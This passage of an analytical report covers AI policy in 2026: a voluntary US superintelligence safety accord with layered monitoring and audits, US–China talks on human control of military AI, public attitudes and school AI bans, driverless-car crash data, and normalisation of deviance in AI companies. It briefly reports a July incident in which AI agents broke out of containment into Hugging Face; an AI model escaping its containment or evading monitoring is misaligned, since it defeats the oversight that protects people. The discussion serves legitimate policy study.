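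Each proposal would burden some companies more than others. Outside evaluators would mostly burden the leading companies, including Anthropic. Chip controls and limits on copying models would mostly burden their Chinese competitors. A limit on the pace of progress could burden either group, depending on whether it lets companies that are behind catch up while the leaders wait.

The Chinese government also suspected a hidden purpose. Beijing dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China and keep it out of AI governance. Yet President Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control, a position that Gold (2026) contrasted with Trump's in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.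 Xi can want human control and still reject a plan that would keep China behind. Amodei's fear of an AI disaster is similarly compatible with wanting the United States to stay ahead.

### An accord without penalties

Two weeks after rejecting the slowdown, Trump signed a safety agreement with the industry, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia also signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary. Leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

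The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The outside auditor resembles the first step of Amodei's plan, but the accord has nothing like his limits on the pace of progress. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or standard method of testing. Two companies could therefore both comply after very different checks.

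Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On the same day he ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Renaming AI, like renaming the institutes, is easier than imposing new duties, but the accord does commit its signatories to outside checks that the administration had not asked for before.

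### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the first meeting, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communication. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

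After Trump and Xi met in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He added that the race with China would continue (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

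The two governments did not put the military understanding into any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted by Rediff (2026). In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement in their official summaries (BusinessLive's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024)). The new understanding covers many more decisions than the 2024 agreement but is less formally documented.

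It also leaves important words undefined. A "major" action might mean a missile strike or only the start of a war, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is technically "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The administration punished Anthropic for refusing to support lethal autonomous warfare, then agreed with Xi to keep humans involved in major military actions. The two positions are compatible if the government wanted to set such limits itself instead of leaving them to a supplier. The administration has not given up autonomous weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that on 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

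### National interest as obstacle and motive

One reading of these events is that national interest overrides safety. Trump postponed the June order because he feared losing ground to China, and he rejected the slowdown for the same reason. The final version of the order gave testers a third of the time that the earlier draft allowed. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

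In June, the Commerce Department drove a leading American model off the market for 18 days, which it would not have done if competition with China always came first. The suspension hurt Anthropic, and critics complained at the time that it helped Chinese developers.

The opposite reading is that the government acted out of national interest. The administration had taken a hands-off approach to AI until Mythos showed that a model could threaten banks, hospitals and government networks. It then issued an executive order within two months. Security agencies already had the staff, legal powers and vocabulary to deal with cyberattacks, and an attack might come from a foreign enemy.

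National interest explains the timing better, but it leads officials to act on some risks and neglect others. They acted quickly on cyber abilities, slowly and without penalties on the loss of human control, and hardly at all on bias. The medical chatbot's failures would not have interested the agencies behind the June order, because they do not threaten the state.

The response to Mythos also complicates the argument that politics decides what counts as safe. The administration wanted both security and a lead over China before and after April 2026, but the technical facts about what a model could do had changed. Political interests did not create the thousands of software flaws, though they determined which facts officials noticed and how strict a rule they would tolerate.

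Federal AI policy can change quickly partly because of its legal form. Congress has passed nothing like the EU's AI Act, so a president can create policy by order and reverse it the same way. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. A statute would be harder to undo when the political mood changes, which is an advantage only if Congress gets the rules roughly right.

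## How do public attitudes limit what gets deployed?

A school board, a court or a company afraid of losing customers can keep an AI system from users without any action by the national government. If public norms drive these decisions, countries where the public is warier of AI should deploy less of it. This is hard to test, partly because surveys give conflicting results about which countries those are.

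### What surveys can compare

In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed about 33,000 people in 25 countries, including about 5,000 in the United States. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

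Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. They asked how willing people were to trust AI, meaning to rely on its output or share information with it. The share who were willing ranged from 25% in Finland to 79% in Nigeria, and averaged 39% in advanced economies and 57% in emerging ones.

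The two surveys give different impressions of the same countries. In Pew's survey, only 28% of Japanese people were more concerned than excited about AI, below the median of 34%. In Gillespie's, 70% were at least moderately worried, and only Finland trusted AI less than Japan did. Three-quarters of South Koreans told Gillespie's team that they were excited, while 22% told Pew that they were more excited than concerned. Much of the difference comes from the wording. Pew asked people to weigh excitement against concern and offered a middle answer, which 55% of Japanese and 61% of South Koreans chose. Gillespie's team asked about each feeling separately, so one person could count as both excited and worried.

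Sampling is a bigger problem in poorer countries. Pew interviewed people in India face to face and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Gillespie and colleagues ran their survey online, and 80% of their respondents in emerging economies, including India, said they used AI regularly. Those respondents are unlikely to be typical of their countries, so some of the trust the survey found in emerging economies may be particular to people who are often online. Pew's finding that only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned also needs care, because about a quarter gave no answer.

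Survey results on trust in government vary just as much. Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, twice the share in Greece. In *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 index of AI trends, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that survey. How countries rank on attitudes to AI therefore depends a good deal on who conducts the survey, what they ask and how they ask it.

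### Which dangers people read about

The news may influence which harms people have in mind when they answer. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles describing harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. The model's sorting agreed well with their own on 300 examples.

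Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles and 25% of the Israeli ones. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 26% of Israeli articles and 16% of Indian ones. Privacy was the only category without a statistically significant difference between countries.

Coverage differed about as much within the United States as between countries. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% from left-wing ones, a wider gap than between Israel and India. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing outlets described mortgage programs that turned down applicants of colour and a facial recognition error that led to a pregnant woman's arrest. People on both sides might tell a pollster that they worry about biased AI, yet demand opposite changes to the same model.

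The sample is lopsided. Nearly two-thirds of the articles were American, and only about 460 of those came from outlets rated as right-wing. The researchers could retrieve just 17.5% of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls and dead links. English-language papers are also a poor guide to what most Israelis or Indians read. The researchers did not question readers, so the study cannot show that coverage changed their minds.

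### The school bans

On 2 September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from the age of two up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school pupils (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Hours later Los Angeles suspended access for all its students for the school year. Until then, students there aged 13 or over could use approved tools after some training, according to K-12 Dive.

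New York's rule has many exceptions. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, and pupils may use it if they have disabilities, are learning English or take courses such as computer science. Up to 50,000 high school students will try five approved products under supervision, some for as little as 15 minutes a week. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned at every age.

Mayor Zohran Mamdani justified the moratorium by saying he had seen no study showing that AI benefits young pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office). This puts the burden of proof on the sellers. They can point to some studies that found gains from personalised AI tutors, though others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). New York's pilots may not settle the matter, because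 they are in high schools and will produce little evidence about the younger children whom the moratorium covers.

Parents had campaigned in New York City and Los Angeles, where school districts will find their bans on students' use of generative AI hard to enforce. New York City Public Schools defines generative AI as AI that creates new text, images, audio or other content, which now includes features in search engines, translation programs and presentation software. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) reports that Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries above Google's search results, which they can hardly avoid seeing. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that districts probably mean to turn off chatbots and tools that do students' work for them. Students can still use those at home.

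### Other ways to turn disapproval into a limit

Purchasing rules cover more products than bans because they also apply to products officials have not thought to name. New York will review every piece of technology in its schools, checking the seller's safety record and the evidence that the product helps pupils learn, and will bar anything that is not "mission-critical". Big customers can also change the product. In 2026 a teachers' union demanded safeguards on Claude for Teachers, a version of Anthropic's chatbot, and the company agreed to let school districts add privacy and safety protections to their contracts, according to Education Week.

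Users can decline a product. In March 2025 South Korea introduced AI textbooks that adapted lessons to each pupil. The government had planned to make them compulsory, but after protests from parents and teachers it let schools choose, and only about a third adopted them. In August parliament removed their status as official textbooks, and many of those schools stopped using them. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI of the 25 publics in Pew's survey that spring, but that did not prevent opposition to the textbooks. Party politics also mattered, because the textbooks had been a project of President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents came to power in June.

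A family's lawsuit can push a company to restrict its product without a new law. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. That October the company said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families. The prospect of a trial, bad publicity and pressure from politicians led the company to act before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

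Companies also withdraw features without being sued. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, after it drew America's founders and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, in response to an earlier complaint that image generators mostly drew white people. In following that public norm, its engineers broke another one, historical accuracy. Google took about six months to bring the feature back, and then only for some users.

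### How safe must a driverless car be?

Driverless cars allow a better test than chatbots, because researchers can count injuries per mile and compare them with what people say they would accept. *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) reports four studies in China and South Korea. Participants in both countries wanted driverless cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars. Even when the two were described as equally safe, people found the driverless car's risk less acceptable, mainly because they trusted it less.

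The similar answers from a one-party state and a democracy suggest that this demand is not limited to one political culture, though two East Asian countries are a narrow sample. However, *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) cites an early survey of people from 109 countries that found substantial differences in general attitudes to automated cars.

Researchers have several explanations for the extra demand. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises work by Azim Shariff and colleagues, who found that people distrust algorithms, are angrier when a machine causes harm than when a person does, and prefer a human to be in control even if the outcome is the same. The paper also cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did.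 They may have had more experience of bad human driving. Chauncey Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risk might suggest the opposite, since pedestrians never chose to share the road with these cars.

The best crash data come from Waymo, Google's sister company, whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The table shows crashes in which anybody was hurt, regardless of who was at fault. The rate for human drivers is an estimate for the same kinds of road in the same areas.

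| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10.0 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.3 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 8.0 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 5.6 |

Overall, the cars meet the standard that Liu's participants set, but they would fall short of it in Phoenix and Los Angeles. The cars perform similarly in every city, so most of the variation in the last column comes from the human drivers, who have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A standard of "five times safer than people" would therefore allow a car in a city with dangerous traffic and bar the same car from a city with safer traffic.

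Waymo's researchers also raised the human crash rate in the overall result, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it the cars would appear about 3.8 times safer instead of 5.6. The researchers did not adjust the human rate for crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, and the advantage there is larger. Waymo had about 3 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

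Deaths are still too rare to show on their own whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 1.25 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was at most a fifth of the human rate.

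The data are Waymo's own, but the company takes them from crash reports that federal regulators require and publishes enough detail for outsiders to check. The results have also changed little as the cars have spread. An earlier Waymo paper covering 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and the current figure is 93%. Zipper (2026), a transport writer, is sceptical of many enthusiasts' conclusion that rules holding back driverless cars are in effect killing people. One reason for doubt is that the comparison assumes each robotaxi trip replaces a trip by an average driver. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the bus gains little safety and adds a car to the road.

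### Who lets them drive

Approval of driverless cars has not closely followed their crash records. Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is greatest in San Francisco, yet the city's officials have been among its most determined critics. They could not refuse the service, because California leaves the decision to state agencies. In August 2023, one of those agencies allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to charge for rides at all hours, although the city's fire and transport departments had objected that stalled cars blocked fire engines. Texas also prevents its cities from banning driverless cars. In New York State, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing paid driverless services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. A University of Texas at Austin survey found that three in four Americans think communities should have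 a say in how transport uses AI, but communities mostly have no say in the places with the most driverless cars.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after a single crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about six metres. The department said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise had told officials about the first impact but had not pointed out the dragging. A review that Cruise commissioned found that its staff had tried to play officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and had relied on it to show the dragging. General Motors,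 Cruise's owner, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

The crash revealed a fault that every Cruise car shared, though one crash is little evidence of a fleet's injury rate. Officials also learned that they could not rely on the company to tell them about such faults. Waymo kept its permits throughout, so the regulators were not simply giving in to hostility towards driverless cars. The episode also makes the demand for a fourfold or fivefold margin look less irrational, because people who suspect that a company's figures leave something out have good reason to ask for more than a narrow improvement.

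The public is sometimes angry about harms that crash data leave out. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out to request remote help, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* points out that nobody was hurt, while about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day without making the news. That comparison is fair for injuries, but dozens of cars stopping at once for the same reason can block an ambulance, and human drivers rarely all fail together.

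### Which answers count as safe?

Chatbots have no safety measure equivalent to injuries per mile for cars, so developers pay people to judge whether answers are safe, then train and test models on those judgements. The results therefore depend partly on who the raters are. In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google released DICES, a dataset built to study disagreement between raters. One part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, each judged by 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India. Developers more often use a handful of raters and keep only the majority's verdict.

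A majority label can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 60 people, 30 from each of two groups, judge whether an AI's answer is safe. If 24 people in the first group and 9 in the second call it unsafe, the majority label is "unsafe", with 55% of the vote. A developer who asked only five of the 60, picked at random, would get a majority for "safe" about 40% of the time. A developer who recruited only from the second group would usually label the answer safe, and the dataset would not show that most of the first group considered it unsafe.

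Later researchers have measured disagreements of this kind. Aida Davani and colleagues (2024) had more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rate how offensive about 4,500 English sentences were. Ratings differed substantially between regions, and these differences were related to the raters' moral values. Dalia Ali and colleagues (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 28% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

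Ali's team then trained models on the ratings and found that models trained on different groups' preferences behaved noticeably differently. Training that preserved disagreements in the ratings reduced toxic output by about 53% more than training on majority votes. Politics and engineering are hard to separate here because deciding whose objections count changes how well a technical measure works.

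These are average differences, and people within a country or group also disagree. Raters who disagree about a crude joke may still all object to instructions for making a nerve agent. The studies mostly concern offence and tone, so they are weak evidence about the catastrophic risks that frontier developers test for.

### Local versions and their limits

Companies adapt their products to different countries mainly in response to law. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the sexual images that later prompted the EU's ban on "nudification" apps. Grok's developer, xAI, then stopped users from making pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal.

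In February 2026, OpenAI published a policy saying that local versions of ChatGPT could adapt to a country's language, customs and school curriculum, and it was testing a version for students in Estonia. Where the law requires the company to leave something out, ChatGPT is supposed to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI also said that no local version could override its fundamental rules, including those against helping with persecution or mass surveillance. A government that controls access to a large market could pressure OpenAI to break these promises. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, which avoids the problem there, though their stated reasons have more to do with security than censorship.

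A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot make users in other countries keep the national norms it built into the model. DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square, as Chinese rules require. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained a copy to answer such questions and released it as R1 1776.

### Does opinion come first?

Across countries, general attitudes are a poor guide to policy. In the survey by Gillespie's team, 68% of people in China were willing to trust AI, one of the highest figures in the world, yet chatbots there need official clearance. People in the United States are much warier, but chatbots don't need clearance there. Trust may partly result from regulation, if people believe somebody has checked the product. The Chinese figure may also be high because people in a one-party state hesitate to criticise a technology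 that their government promotes.

Governments also ignore clear majorities. Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023 although polls that month showed most Germans opposed the closure. In the United States, a New York Times poll in September 2026 found that 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centres that power AI, but dozens of bills on AI safety were stuck in Congress, according to The Indian Express. Voters can oppose data centres without wanting models tested, and some may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Still, Gillespie and colleagues found that 70% of people across the 47 countries they surveyed thought AI needed regulation, and many of those countries have passed little AI regulation.

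Opinions about AI regulation sometimes follow party politics. When Pew asked Americans in March 2025 whether they trusted their country to regulate AI, 54% of Republicans said they did, compared with 36% of Democrats. Donald Trump had returned to office two months earlier, and many people's answers probably reflected their views of the president. Asking the same people before and after a change of government would show how much of the gap came from their views on AI.

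Public opinion also changes in response to events. Gillespie's team put the same questions to people in 17 countries shortly before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and again two years later. The share worried about AI rose from 49% to 62%, and the share willing to rely on it fell from 52% to 43%. Worry increased in 15 of the 17 countries, despite their very different cultures and governments. Experience of the same few products might explain such a widely shared change, which national character cannot.

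Public attitudes had their clearest effects where a small, organised group confronted someone who could act alone. Parents in New York and Los Angeles needed to persuade a mayor and a school district, not a majority of Americans, and the federal Education Department had said in August that limits on classroom devices were a local matter. In Chicago, school board candidates signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI. By contrast, people who want Congress to require safety tests have to win over hundreds of legislators against intense corporate lobbying, and some of those legislators preferred to leave the subject until after the midterm elections.

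## Does the culture inside AI companies decide whether safeguards work?

Laws and public pressure leave most decisions about an AI model to the company that builds it. Its staff choose the tests, judge whether a worrying result matters and set the release date. A careless company can skip its safeguards. Less obviously, staff at a conscientious company may carry out every required check and, in doing so, gradually persuade themselves to accept a fault.

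The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan drew the idea of normalisation of deviance from the disaster.

### How NASA learned to live with burnt seals

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. Neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch them. But in a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly where Thiokol had predicted it would close. Thiokol thought this was unimportant. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic joint.

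The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that on the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into an O-ring. In December 1982 NASA acknowledged that the backup ring might not seal, so one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required such systems to survive a single failure, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983. Gas burned two more rings in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that the burning could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, a margin roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper. NASA approved the next launch, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

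Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes a five-step sequence that NASA repeated launch after launch:

1. Engineers find unexpected damage and treat it as a sign of danger.
2. Officials formally record the danger.
3. Engineers analyse the damage.
4. Officials formally accept the risk on the strength of that analysis.
5. The shuttle flies again and returns safely.

The safe return then became evidence for the next decision. Engineers began comparing new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, in which gas never reached the rings.

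### Following the rules

The commission blamed managers for putting the schedule first and breaking rules to keep to it. Vaughan expected to agree, and chose Challenger as an example of misconduct. Thirteen months into her research, she discovered that the supposed violations complied with NASA's procedures. In 1985, for example, NASA had placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious damage, then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Inside NASA, a constraint required an extra review and a waiver was the signed record of that review, but the commission thought managers had ignored a ban. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had also written the analyses that justified earlier launches.

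NASA staff did not follow every rule. According to the commission, they did not enter the 1981 damage in the usual tracking system or report it to the top-level review before the next flight. Two officials suggested that NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that a launch less than a week away could go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this. But these lapses cannot explain why people who knew all about the damage thought it was safe to fly.

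Vaughan's explanation has three parts. The warnings were ambiguous, because flights with damage were followed by flights without it. Tight budgets and schedules made compromise between cost and safety feel normal to engineers as well as managers. And the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, though nobody was keeping it secret. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued for a day over thick packages of charts, while the top level got a two-page, ten-minute summary.

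In a teleconference on 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Its managers then withdrew the advice, though its engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the advice nor the objections, and that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

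NASA already had evidence that cold mattered. The commission's list covers 23 earlier flights whose boosters came back for inspection. In all four flights below 65°F (18°C), gas had burned, heated or blown past an O-ring between booster segments. This happened in only three of the 19 warmer flights. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4% chance that all four cold flights were among the seven with damage. Choosing the 65°F cutoff after seeing the data exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but Challenger's joints were at 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight.

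Engineers redesigned the joint, and it did not fail again in the next 110 flights. But in 2003, NASA lost Columbia and its crew after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and staff had come to accept it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan attributes both accidents to the same process. She worked for the board that investigated Columbia, and the board used her account of Challenger, so its agreement with her is not independent confirmation.

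One finding does not depend on her theory. After Challenger, the commission told NASA to give a central safety office direct authority over safety staff. NASA created the office, but safety staff at each centre were still funded by the programmes they were checking. The new joint removed one danger, but this funding arrangement made the next one harder to stop. This is stronger evidence that it matters who pays and commands safety staff than that anybody's attitudes matter.

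### Are AI companies on the same path?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are normalizing deviance. They draw four conditions from the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, then look for each in AI companies.

| Condition | Example from an older industry | Claimed counterpart in AI | Main support offered |
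|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule | Competition between companies and with China | Theory and history of technological races |
| False assurance from past success | Safe flights with burnt O-rings | Good test scores and releases without a disaster | Known gaps in tests; OpenAI's July 2026 incident |
| Structural secrecy | Warnings that never reached Three Mile Island's operators | Safety researchers' concerns that may not affect a release | Public resignations |
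| Weak independent oversight | Boeing staff doing the regulator's certification work | Companies that write, run and enforce their own tests | Companies' safety frameworks |

The point about oversight is the firmest because anyone can check it. Even California's law on frontier models lets each company set its own limits on risk. The evidence for the point about pressure is weaker than it looks. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who urge caution inside AI companies must now prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers had to. They cite four works, but three date from 2018 or earlier and so cannot describe how today's companies decide on a release.

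The July break-in at Hugging Face shows that one of OpenAI's safeguards failed, but not that staff had seen smaller escapes and learned to accept them. To establish that, investigators would need the kind of record Vaughan had, which included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and rewritten policies would also be consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. All three of their cases were disasters, so the cases cannot show how often the same conditions end harmlessly. AI companies also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. The paper is therefore mostly an analogy, but a useful one, because researchers can use it to decide which records to ask for.

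### Safety as a property of the whole system

The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model sorts things into categories. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such score can establish safety, because harm also depends on the people who choose the model's goal, the incentives they work under and how others use the result. The system as a whole can cause harm even when each part works as intended.

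American health care providers used an AI program to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of illness. Providers had spent less on Black patients than on white patients who were equally ill, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. A model that predicted spending more accurately would have had the same fault.

The same reasoning applies to human oversight, a common safeguard in company policies and laws. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road with a bicycle. The software failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. People who watch a machine that usually works soon stop paying close attention, so assigning a person to supervise it may do more to determine who gets blamed for an accident than to prevent one.

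Kroll and colleagues rely mainly on published cases, and they do not handle all of them carefully. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure by Chernobyl's operators, but the staff had left fewer control rods in the core than the rules required. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself and prefer to study particular systems in use. That is hard to reconcile with the July incident, where the agents' own behaviour was a large part of the danger. But people had decided how to contain the agents and how closely to watch them, so the incident still supports the wider argument.

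Their most practical evidence comes from the software industry. Large internet companies use site reliability engineering, a method in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will tolerate. A service with a 99.9% uptime target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages use up this "error budget", engineers can hold back new features until the service recovers. Managers can overrule them, but the method is designed to make that difficult.

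An AI company could adopt a similar rule for safety failures, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to keep releasing. But outages are frequent and obvious, and they cost the company money. A dangerous ability may go unnoticed until somebody uses it, and the victims may not be customers. The method therefore suits common failures, such as bad medical advice, much better than rare catastrophes.

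### Why a safety culture is hard to build in AI

David Manheim, a policy researcher, wants AI companies to develop a safety culture, but he gives several reasons why this will be harder for them than it was for airlines or nuclear plants. People in AI do not agree on what the main dangers are. Pilots share their passengers' risk on every flight, whereas the worst harms from AI are rare, lie mostly in the future and would fall largely on other people. Routines such as checklists and drills keep workers in older industries attentive to safety, but they work best against familiar dangers. Many AI researchers also come from universities, where few people worry about the harm their work might do, or from start-ups that prize speed, and such habits are hard to change once they take hold.

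Manheim also points out that an airline or a nuclear plant expects to stop operating when it has a serious safety problem, while AI companies have not had to. This is less true now. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 18 days because of the US government's order, and since the July incident engineers have had a recent failure to rehearse. The other obstacles remain. In his view, audits and attempts to break a model's safeguards can help, but a company that doesn't care about safety will treat them as formalities.

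Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, argues in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that culture is the setting in which people make sense of their work, so nobody can isolate it as a cause and adjust it. Kroll and colleagues repeat her complaint that engineers talk about culture as though it were an operating system to install. Silbey adds that talk of safety culture often shifts responsibility to the workers with the least power.

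A 2005 accident at the oil company BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170, illustrates her concern. BP named tired workers as a root cause. An independent panel replied that managers had relied on routine overtime when they could have hired more people.

Silbey's argument also counts against the claim that a bad culture will cause an AI disaster. If culture cannot be separated from everything else in an organisation, no evidence could confirm or refute that claim. Researchers can test narrower claims, such as that safety staff who can block a release prevent more failures than those who can only advise.

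### What outsiders can observe

A company's safety framework is the closest thing in AI to NASA's original design standard. It sets out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Three revisions in 2025 and 2026 loosened earlier commitments:

- In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.
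- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that one of its security standards had to guard against, about a week before releasing the first model covered by that standard.
- In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause by itself if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

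Barkett and colleagues suggest judging such changes by what precedes them. A company that is learning would revise its rules after new safety evidence, whereas one that is normalising danger would do so after competitive events. On that test, OpenAI's change and Anthropic's second one look like normalising danger, since both companies gave competition as a reason. But their staff openly chose to change the rule, while NASA's engineers moved their standard a little at a time without noticing how far it had gone. Commercial pressure can weaken a safeguard in either way, but only the gradual, unnoticed kind of change is normalisation of deviance. Three revisions are also too few to establish a pattern.

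Published safety tests reveal less about a company's culture than they once did. Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers published theirs. The other five may have tested too, because China's filing system requires developers to satisfy officials, not the public. In California and the European Union, the law now requires the largest developers to disclose some of their safety work, so disclosure there may reflect legal compliance as much as good safety habits. A published test also doesn't show whether a bad result would have delayed the release.

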